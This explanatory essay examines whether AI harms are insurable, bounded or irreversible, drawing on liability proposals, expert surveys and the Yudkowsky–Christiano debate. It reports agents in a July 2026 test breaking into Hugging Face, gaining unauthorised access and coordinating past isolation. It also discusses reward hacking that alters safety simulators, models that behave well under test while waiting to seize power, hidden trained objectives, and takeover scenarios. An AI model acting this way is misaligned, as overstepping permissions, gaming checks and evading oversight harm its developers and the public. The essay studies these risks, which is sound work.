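In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has an exclusion it calls "absolute". More insurers have since asked regulators to approve exclusions, but Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions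 Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) says it may take some time to find out how many will use them.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. That is a reason to limit payouts for a shared failure. Broad AI exclusions go further, because they can also remove cover for a single shop whose chatbot libels a customer. Insurance handles such small, separate harms best, and insurers would have learned something about AI from the claims.

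Some companies now sell policies for these harms. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company backed by insurers at Lloyd's, began covering AI tools that perform worse than when it assessed them, such as a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95 to 85 percent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests AI agents against a safety standard and insures those that pass, much as the boiler company inspected what it insured. These policies usually pay at most tens of millions of dollars. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is less than the private insurance at a single American reactor site. One person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower than $300 million.

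### Paying before the catastrophe

A company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but its expected payment is at most $100 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Several proposals try to make AI developers pay for the risk they create while they can still afford to.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes a scheme based on the one for nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit, whether or not they were negligent, and would have to insure against that liability. Trout expects insurers to study the causes of such accidents, monitor developers and press for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done. He would also apply the scheme to events that could easily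 have become catastrophes, which would give insurers a reason to track near misses.

This scheme works only if insurers will sell the cover. If they refuse, a legal duty to buy it becomes a ban on the activity. If they agree only because the limit is low, the policy leaves most of the danger uncovered. Congress solved the same problem for nuclear power in 1957 by providing public money for losses above the private limit. But nuclear insurers have inspectors who know how reactors fail, and nobody yet understands nearly as well how advanced AI fails.

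For the uninsurable part, Trout suggests in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the government act as insurer and charge developers a fee based on the risk. If an AI system had a one in a million chance each year of causing a catastrophe valued at $10 trillion, the fee would be $10 million a year, which Trout would spend on safety research. With no past losses to set the price, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would also ask them to predict each other's answers and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. This is meant to encourage experts to answer honestly, but it can't make them well informed. If honest estimates of the yearly chance ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, the fee could be anything from $100,000 to $1 billion a year.

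The law professor Gabriel Weil would use the courts instead. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, its developer should also pay for the catastrophe the system risked. Suppose the same system also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage. For the developer to bear the catastrophe's full expected cost of $10 million a year, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for that accident, because the developer would have only a one in 1,000 chance of paying them each year.

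A developer could reduce this bill without making a catastrophe less likely. If it halved the chance of the smaller accident alone, its expected payments would halve too. Weil therefore wants the extra damages to depend on how much precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. He also favours compulsory insurance, since many developers could not pay such a sum.

American courts could not easily make such an award today. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the actual harm would rarely be constitutional. The $10 billion in the example is a hundred times the harm. Legislators could change some of these rules, but a jury would still have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a million or one in ten million. The lower estimate would cut the extra damages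 from $10 billion to $1 billion.

Such damages might also discourage openness. NASA gets pilots to report incidents by protecting them from punishment, but under Weil's proposal a developer that disclosed a frightening accident could owe billions in damages. Courts or legislators would need to be lenient with developers that disclose accidents and harsh with those that conceal them. His proposal still has an advantage over the government fee, because it starts from an event that has happened and gives both sides a reason to investigate it.

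### When nobody is left to pay

Every compensation scheme moves money from people a disaster spared to people it harmed, so it works only if most of the economy survives. Price-Anderson depends on dozens of solvent reactor owners, and TRIA depends on surcharges that businesses pay in later years. The Treasury's loan to Pool Re has no formal limit, but the Treasury can lend only what it can tax or borrow. No scheme can compensate the dead, and nobody could award compensation to survivors if a catastrophe destroyed the courts. Under Price-Anderson, for example, a federal court must approve a plan before payments can exceed 15 percent of the funds.

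The fee and the extra damages can still influence a developer in advance, because they are collected while the developer and the courts still exist. But a developer may pay and go ahead anyway. A $10 million fee is small for a company that expects to earn billions, and if the true risk is a thousand times higher than the estimate, the fee will not have stopped the company. A charge works best when a mistake in setting it can be corrected later, so it is a poor substitute for a prohibition when the first mistake could leave no chance to correct it.

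An insurer's refusal to cover AI would not by itself show that AI is too dangerous to build, though people sometimes argue that it would. Insurers stopped covering terrorism in the United States after 2001, and the backstop that replaced them has never paid a claim. In the example of the 1,000 companies, each company has a 1 percent chance of failing whether or not they would all fail together, but an insurer might cover them if they would fail separately and refuse if they would fail together. An insurer might also refuse because it has too little data or suspects that only the most careless companies will apply.

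An insurer's willingness to sell a policy does not show that an activity is safe. Insurers cover every American power reactor, but only up to $500 million per site. They could keep doing so profitably even if they believed a far worse accident was possible. The policy limit reflects how much the insurer is prepared to lose, and an accident can cost other people much more.

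## Which AI harms are limited per incident, and which may not be?

A thief can use AI to copy a person's voice and empty a bank account. The thief can't take more than the account holds, and the bank can sometimes refund the victim. If somebody used AI to help create a contagious disease, nobody could say in advance how far the harm would spread. Most of the harms people expect from AI are harder to classify.

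### Six tests

These questions help to sort them:

1. How many people can one incident reach?
2. Does the harm spread by itself, as an infection or a computer worm does?
3. Can it grow faster than people can respond?
4. Do many systems fail together?
5. Can people undo it?
6. Does it damage the means of correction, such as investigators, courts, communications or government?

The size of an incident depends mostly on how far and how fast the harm spreads. Suppose each case of a harm causes R new cases on average. If R is 0.5, one case leads to an average total of 2 cases, including the first. If R is 0.9, the total is 10. If R is above 1, the number of cases can keep growing until people intervene or no potential victims are left. A harm that doubles every three days is 32 times as large after 15 days and about 1,000 times as large after 30, so stopping it on day 15 instead of day 30 prevents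 about 97 percent of the harm.

A harm can fail one test and still be bounded. A murder can't be undone, for example, but it doesn't stop the police from investigating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain separately how it starts, how it spreads, why nobody stops it and why nobody recovers. Evidence for one step does not establish the others. The paper also distinguishes human extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence, which people could survive in comfort.

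The table applies the tests. The confidence in the last column is about the placement, not about how likely the harm is.

| Harm | Reach of one incident | Spreads by itself | Outruns the response | Many systems fail together | People can undo it | Damages correction | Placement (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deepfakes | One victim to many thousands | No | Often | Rarely | Some losses | Slightly, through lost trust | Bounded (high) |
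| Error by a single agent | Whatever it can access | No | Often | Only if copies share the fault | Often | Rarely | Bounded (high) |
| Attack on infrastructure | A region or an industry | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, except deaths | For days or weeks | Probably bounded (medium) |
| Misuse of a contagious disease | Possibly most of the world | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody is immune | No | Possibly | Potentially unbounded (medium) |
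| Loss of control | Unknown | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, among copies of a model | Unknown | Yes | Potentially unbounded (low) |
| Concentration of power | A country or more | Yes, power helps win more | Sometimes | Possibly | With difficulty | Yes, directly | Potentially irrecoverable (low) |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Most people | Through competition | May go unnoticed | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No single incident (low) |

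### Fraud and mistakes by single agents

People are poor at spotting AI-generated fakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped prepare for governments, cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. In another study it cites, people recognised 10.7 percent of AI-generated videos without warning labels and 21.6 percent with them. The main limits on the loss from a fraud are therefore how much money the victims have and how much of it banks will transfer. Fraudsters have persuaded executives to send them millions, which is a large loss for a company but a small one for a country.

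Money is easier to restore than privacy. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said that someone had made fake intimate images of them. Such harm may be permanent for the victim, even though society can still investigate and change the law.

A forged video could do more damage if it started a bank run or a war, but someone would first have to get it in front of people who would act on it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content makes up only about 1 percent of what social media users see flagged as misleading. That is some evidence against a large effect so far, though people can't flag fakes they don't notice.

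An AI agent's permissions and abilities limit the harm it can do in one incident. An agent that can edit one company's files can ruin those files, but the company can restore them if it keeps backups elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues found that current methods make errors rarer, but not rare enough for many high-stakes uses. They estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each person gave an agent one task a week and one task in a million went badly wrong, there would be at least 700 such failures a week. As long as these failures stayed separate, they would resemble road crashes, and developers could learn from them in the same way.

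Incidents may not stay separate when agents influence each other. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes a record left by one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside the task's intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The high confidence in the table applies to one agent with limited access, not to hundreds that influence each other.

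### Attacks on infrastructure

AI has made it easier to attack computer systems. In November 2025 an AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion, while people made the critical decisions. With that much of the work automated, the same people could carry out five to ten times as many intrusions. Such automation increases the number of incidents more directly than the size of each one.

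As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out entirely by itself. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made that finding out of date. AI also helps defenders. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. A company that finds a flaw before attackers do can repair it.

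The damage from these attacks is limited mainly because people can usually repair what an attacker breaks. After NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage, most of the world still had electricity, telephones and working computers. An attack on several power grids could make repairs harder, because repair crews need telephones and telephone networks need power. A permanent failure everywhere seems unlikely, because grids use different equipment and operators can run some of it by hand. Confidence in this judgment is only medium, because nobody has had to restart several large grids at once while an attacker was still interfering.

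### Biological misuse

An attacker needs more chemicals or explosives to harm more people with them, whereas a contagious disease can keep spreading on its own. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and societies still worked well enough to develop vaccines, but nobody can show that they would during a deadlier pandemic. The harm from an AI-assisted biological attack may therefore not be limited per incident, even if the AI has no goals of its own and isn't more intelligent than people.

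It is less clear how much AI adds to the danger. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that a recent model did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out a procedure, and researchers can't safely or ethically run the most direct test of whether AI makes up for a lack of them.

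The safeguards also protect only some models. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), other people can remove the safeguards from their copies, and the developer can't recall those copies.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The usual argument for expecting this does not assume that machines hate people. Bostrom's thought experiment describes an extremely capable system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It resists being switched off because it could then make no more paperclips, and it takes resources that people need because it can use them to make more.

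This harm counts as potentially unbounded only if three disputed assumptions hold: AI systems will become capable enough to overcome human resistance, some of them will pursue goals in ways that conflict with human survival or control, and people will fail to stop them in time.

There is some evidence for the second assumption. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Großmann notes that METR classed the Hugging Face attack as a "misalignment incident", meaning that the agents did something their developer had not intended. The evidence for the other two assumptions is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. The agents of July 2026 were more capable, but OpenAI could still shut them down once it knew what they were doing.

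People who doubt that AI will cause human extinction have a good case on present evidence. An AI that can plan an attack may still lack the factories, electricity and cooperation to carry it out. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger seriously, point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster need not kill everyone. They also reject the idea that every capable system must seek power. Some researchers go further and expect AI to be a normal technology that spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

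Sceptics can also object that nobody can show a limit to the harm from countless imaginary dangers, as Wildavsky and Weiner warned. This is a reason to demand evidence for each step of a frightening story before treating it as a potentially unbounded harm. The evidence for loss of control is incomplete. Researchers have seen AI systems evade restrictions and cooperate against outsiders, but they have not seen one survive a determined attempt to shut it down. This is enough to take the possibility seriously, but not to be very confident about where the harm would end.

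### Power and influence

A small group could use AI to take or keep power without killing many people. The harm would largely be to society's ability to correct the problem, because the group could control the courts, elections and press that might otherwise remove it.

Rulers have always needed other people to work, fight and obey, and this has limited what they can do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) discusses the argument that AI could weaken this limit by replacing the people whose cooperation rulers need. A strike has little effect if machines can do the work, and soldiers can't refuse orders that go to machines instead. Past dictatorships have ended through defections, revolts, defeat in war or the death of a ruler. Nobody knows how many of these could still end a dictatorship that relied on AI, and AI has not yet replaced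 enough workers or soldiers to provide a test.

A more hidden route would be to tamper with a model during training so that it secretly favours whoever tampered with it. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained models to follow simple hidden objectives, but disagree about whether ordinary security would prevent such tampering in practice.

People could also lose influence without anyone seizing it. A company might let AI set its prices because its rivals do, and a government might let AI draft its rules because officials can't keep up. Each decision could be reasonable and easy to reverse at first. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating decisions to AI becomes an existential danger only if people permanently lose the ability to take them back. A government that keeps trained staff, other suppliers and the legal right to overrule the system has not reached that point.

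Early studies suggest that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people too ready to accept its answers. These effects are far less serious than losing control of a civilisation. But Großmann argues that widespread use of AI may change the values by which people judge it, which could make the problem hard to notice. If people gradually came to prefer having AI decide for them, they might not agree that anything had gone wrong, and they might be right. This harm's placement in the table is therefore the least certain.

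### What experts expect by 2030

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of risk. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. In two further rounds, they saw each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The table gives the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years.

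| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but those estimates are for disasters that kill about 800 million people.

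The gap may be smaller than it looks. If deaths from AI disasters had the same tail exponent as deaths in wars, about 0.63, a disaster that killed at least a million people would have a 1.5 percent chance of killing at least 800 million. A 21 percent chance of the smaller disaster would then imply a 0.3 percent chance of the larger one. This comparison is rough, since some experts may have been thinking of financial losses or damage to democracy instead of deaths, and nobody knows the exponent for AI.

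The survey can't show which harms are bounded. Japan recovered from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which cost more than $200 billion. The experts also estimated harm over five years rather than harm per incident, so a million separate frauds that cost $100,000 each would count as a catastrophe in the survey, although no single fraud would threaten anyone's ability to respond.

### How bounded harms can add up

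*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end humanity's prospects. A decisive risk comes from a sudden, enormous event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made people distrust nearly everything they see, household devices give criminals a way into important networks, governments watch everyone, and automation has put many people out of work. Society survives each of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official instructions, governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

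Whether small harms accumulate depends on what they damage. Road deaths do not make it harder to investigate the next crash. Suppose instead that a society's capacity to respond starts at 100 points, that each incident reduces it by 2, and that the society can no longer recover if its capacity falls below 60. If it regains 2 points before the next incident, it can continue indefinitely. If it regains only 1, its capacity falls below 60 after about 40 incidents. Limiting the harm per incident is therefore not enough for safety, because society also has to recover between incidents.

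Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that soon disrupted the whole world. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. The final shock in her scenario, an attack that blacks out three continents, is also far larger than the earlier disruptions and would be a disaster even in a healthy society.

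The idea is still useful because it doesn't depend on a superintelligent machine. But it needs evidence that damage to trust, skills or institutions is building up faster than people repair it, and Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to build and test models that could show this.

### What the law counts

Besides reporting incidents, developers covered by California's SB 53 must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

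The threshold of 50 people is far below any loss that would stop California from responding. That is sensible, because a warning should come well before a harm becomes irrecoverable. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and did not require them to come from one incident.

California's definition applies to a "single incident", so it can miss harm that adds up across many incidents. A thousand separate incidents that killed 40 people each would kill as many people as American roads do in a year, but none would meet the threshold. The definition also doesn't specify whether thousands of wrong medical answers caused by the same flaw are one incident or thousands. Even if they are one, an honest mistake is not among the three kinds of conduct it covers. An outage caused by a faulty AI model could be as costly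 as CrowdStrike's and still fall outside the definition.

Concentrated power and lost influence may involve no deaths or property damage. Legislators have some reason to leave them out of a law about AI accidents, since a company can't easily comply with a duty to prevent something that nobody can measure. Competition, election and employment laws may suit these harms better. The European Union's AI Act is broader, defining systemic risk to include large-scale effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. But the definition sets no numerical threshold, so regulators and companies have more room to disagree about what counts.

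For harms that accumulate, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Such a network would need records of many non-catastrophic incidents. California's reporting rules would supply very few of these records, because they mostly apply only after serious harm.

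## Can smaller AI failures teach enough before one that cannot be undone?

Most researchers who debate catastrophic AI accidents agree that developers learn something from the failures of today's systems, and that some future failure could be irreversible. They disagree about whether developers will learn enough before such a failure, because lessons from systems too weak to cause irreversible harm must still apply to systems that can.

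### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades about AI far more capable than people (artificial superintelligence, or ASI), makes the pessimistic case in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He accepts that experiments on weak systems teach something, but argues that engineers with better theories and tests than AI developers have still lost projects they could not go back and repair.

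The Viking 1 spacecraft landed on Mars in 1976. Nobody could visit it to make repairs, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that the radio link made Viking 1 easier to repair, but the spacecraft was still out of reach.

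AI developers could also lose their means of correcting a mistake. They expect to retrain a faulty model or switch it off, but both require computers that a capable model might tamper with. Viking 1 is an odd example of a failed project, though, because it worked on the surface for more than six years when NASA had planned for 90 days.

Mars Observer is a better example. NASA lost contact with it in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and later exploded. Engineers understood the chemistry and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness in a vacuum. This supports Häfele's point that tests of parts only approximate a test of the whole. The mission could not be recovered, but NASA was able to fly copies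 of the spacecraft's instruments on later missions.

Yudkowsky's other case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929 after learning from the First World War. French planners thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, long enough for them to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through faster than they expected, and France fell within weeks. This case is the closest to AI, because an intelligent opponent was looking for weaknesses and the loser could not try again alone. By his own account, though, French commanders had ignored war games suggesting that Germany might take this route, so France fell partly because they did not act on the correct warning from a small, safe trial.

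He chose three failures, so they can't show how often one-shot projects fail. One reader commented on the essay that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Another pointed out that a single contest helps the weaker side. If the stronger side has a 60 percent chance of winning one game, it has a 68 percent chance of winning a best-of-five match. This could favour people, because an AI that tried to seize power and got caught might not get a second chance either.

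A former aerospace engineer offered early CubeSats, tiny satellites that students often build, as evidence of how often first attempts succeed. About half never worked or stopped transmitting within days. That failure rate is far too high for something that must not fail, but it still leaves a real chance of success on the first try. The rate later dropped to about a fifth, partly because teams could buy types of parts that had already flown, so less of each new satellite was untested.

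### When would a try be critical?

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the question of whether a failure would be final from the question of whether it is likely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because she would not live to learn from her mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. She can still reasonably drink it, because the water is almost certainly not poisoned.

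The comparison to bottled water is correct, but people trust bottled water because they have drunk a great deal of it. Nobody has a record like that for very capable AI, so the claim of a low probability would need other evidence.

Carlsmith also notes that engineers sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing. They managed this by practising where less was at stake. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. He thinks the real worry is that AI developers can't practise this way, and that this claim needs its own argument.

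On one account, the first critical try comes at the moment when AI systems could take over the world if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do, and no longer on their being unable to take over.

| What would be enough for a takeover | Carlsmith's view of the prospects for avoiding this situation |
|---|---|
| One AI agent acting alone | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any single agent |
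| Several agents working together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Several agents seeking power separately within a short time | Harder still, because preventing communication would not be enough |
| Several agents seeking power separately over a long time | Easier than over a short time, because people can deal with each attempt before the next |

People may have dealt with one escaped agent before a second gets going if the two escape six months apart, but they may have to deal with both at once if the gap is only a few days. Carlsmith suggests preventing agents from coordinating, at least while they are only somewhat more capable than people. This could be difficult, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed, because the agents found ways to communicate even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them.

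### What harmless tests leave out

Yudkowsky mainly argues that developers can safely experiment only on AI that could not kill everyone, and that a sufficiently capable AI would know when it could kill everyone. He compares such experiments to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A thief might repay the ten dollars because it wasn't worth stealing, and repeating the test would not expose him.

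Suppose developers think a new model has a 70 percent chance of being reliable and a 20 percent chance of being careless, meaning that it misbehaves in one test in a hundred. The other 10 percent is the chance that it is patient, meaning that it behaves well in every test but would seize power if it safely could. After 1,000 tests without misbehaviour, they can practically rule out carelessness. The chance that the model is dangerous has fallen from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, but the remaining risk is that the model is patient, and a million more tests of the same kind would not reduce it.

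Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accused Yudkowsky of moving between the claim that the first critical try has to succeed and the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from failures before it. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal by trial and error. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers chances to correct them.

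Marks's point would change the example considerably. Suppose a patient model had a 90 percent chance of giving itself away while it was still weak. If developers watched carefully and saw nothing, the chance that they had a patient model would fall to about 1.4 percent. But they might instead catch a clumsy deception, train the model until they no longer saw it, and end up with a model that hid it better.

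In a comment under the 2026 essay, Marks wrote that each level of AI capability carries some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce it. That work includes studying the systems' faults, using the systems for safety research and strengthening society's defences. How much this work helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use that time and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. As in the earlier model of ruin, survival then depends on the initial danger and how much of it each round of learning removes.

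Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he asks whether experiments teach enough, and never said they teach nothing. This is a fair reading of the 2026 essay. But the essay contains no estimate of how much learning would carry over to more capable systems, and his critics don't give one either.

Another reply, apparently by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, treats "first" as a matter of degree, so the less a try resembles everything before it, the more it counts as a first try. He puts humanity's chance of surviving a single first critical try at about two-thirds if ordinary over-optimism is the only problem. But he expects several such tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. At those odds, the chance of surviving two independent tries is 44 percent, and three, 30 percent. The starting figure is a guess, and the tries may not be independent, since a method that worked once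 would be more likely to work again. He also thinks competition between companies makes the odds much worse.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that organisations already insist on practising with AI where less is at stake. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies.

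"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a system will have to prove itself in minor uses long before anyone lets it make important decisions. Its example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot stole them or ignored traffic laws, people would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get near the power it would need to turn the whole world into paperclips. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because each round of learning could be only slightly larger than the last. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

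Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models can deceive people, but see this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the model, such as better computer security. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that had about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until astronomers measured its path more precisely.

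Like Wildavsky, they favor a policy of resilience. They recommend early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which would help no matter how capable AI becomes. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, because a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone who relies on it. They would rather encourage competition and openly released models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. So a policy that helps society recover from limited harms could also make an unlimited harm more likely.

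One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows that an AI system can pass its tests and fail in use without deceiving anyone. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Epic had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use this failure to explain why hospitals and other cautious organisations adopt AI slowly.

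The events of July 2026 are a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which assumes that organisations decide when a system gets more power. The agents gained access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. This happened during a test, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks to come mainly from deployed AI.

But the harm was small, and OpenAI stopped and changed its methods, as the robot example would lead us to expect. OpenAI also found the model far less likely to attack when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means that good behaviour there would have been a poor guide to what the agents did in July. A change of setting can therefore make a very large difference even if agents are not waiting for a chance to do something irreversible, and there is no evidence here that these agents were.

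### Why a weak system's mistakes stay harmless

A system can also become more dangerous by getting better at pursuing a badly chosen objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study reward hacking, in which an AI scores well in a way its designer did not want. Most known cases are harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program in a boat-racing game that kept circling to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect agents trained like this to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, but Marklund and colleagues argue that such agents are harmless only while their abilities are limited.

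One example is an AI agent that maintains an electricity company's software and is rewarded for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. A weak agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one might notice that most power cuts are protective shutdowns, loosen the limits that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its reward would increase, but so would the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid this trick once someone thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

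Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a designer must supply at least a minimum amount of information, I, to avoid catastrophe:

I ≥ D/p

D = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))

V is the lowest performance that does not count as catastrophic. The smaller number v is roughly what a very capable agent pursuing an unrelated objective would achieve by the designer's standards. D therefore measures how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome. Averaged over the environments it might face, a capable agent has at most a probability p of being able to bring about a particular outcome. Many acceptable outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to specify alternatives, and dividing by p accounts for this.

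If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs take up. So the formula alone does not show that a safe objective is impractical. Marklund and colleagues conclude that it is because they suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their pessimism depends heavily on these rough figures. But the formula gives only a minimum, so supplying that much information would not guarantee safety.

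The theorem also requires the designer to fix the objective in advance and score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent must know its environment and find the best possible plan. The value of one outcome must give no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this last condition in a second theorem, where the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether lessons carry over to unfamiliar situations, so a theorem that assumes most of this learning doesn't happen can't settle their argument.

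Developers also usually stop training a model before it has fully optimised its objective, then freeze it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a frozen model might still act as if it were pursuing a fixed objective, and whether developers could avoid catastrophe by updating the objective as they learn.

Another of their theorems, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that even a small amount of information about the designer's wishes can make an agent with limited capability more useful than having no AI at all. Under the conditions of both theorems, greater capability can therefore improve results at first and later cause a catastrophe. A developer could see several generations of AI get steadily more useful without learning how close the turning point was.

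### Evidence that lessons carry over

To measure some of this, developers could write down, before testing a new model, which of the old model's faults they expect to see again, how often, and which corrections they expect to keep working. If 30 corrections all still worked, the failure rate for similar corrections could still be as high as about 10 percent, by the 3/n rule. If old faults kept returning in new forms, that would support Yudkowsky's view. One fault returned this way in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents found another way to communicate soon after the company's repairs.

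Studies spanning larger gaps between models would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could apply only the tests and corrections that existed in 2024 to models from 2026 and count the dangerous behaviours these methods missed. One team could also train a capable model to pursue a secret aim, and another could try to find that aim using methods developed on weaker models. The second experiment would be useful only if the planted aim resembled one that might arise by accident.

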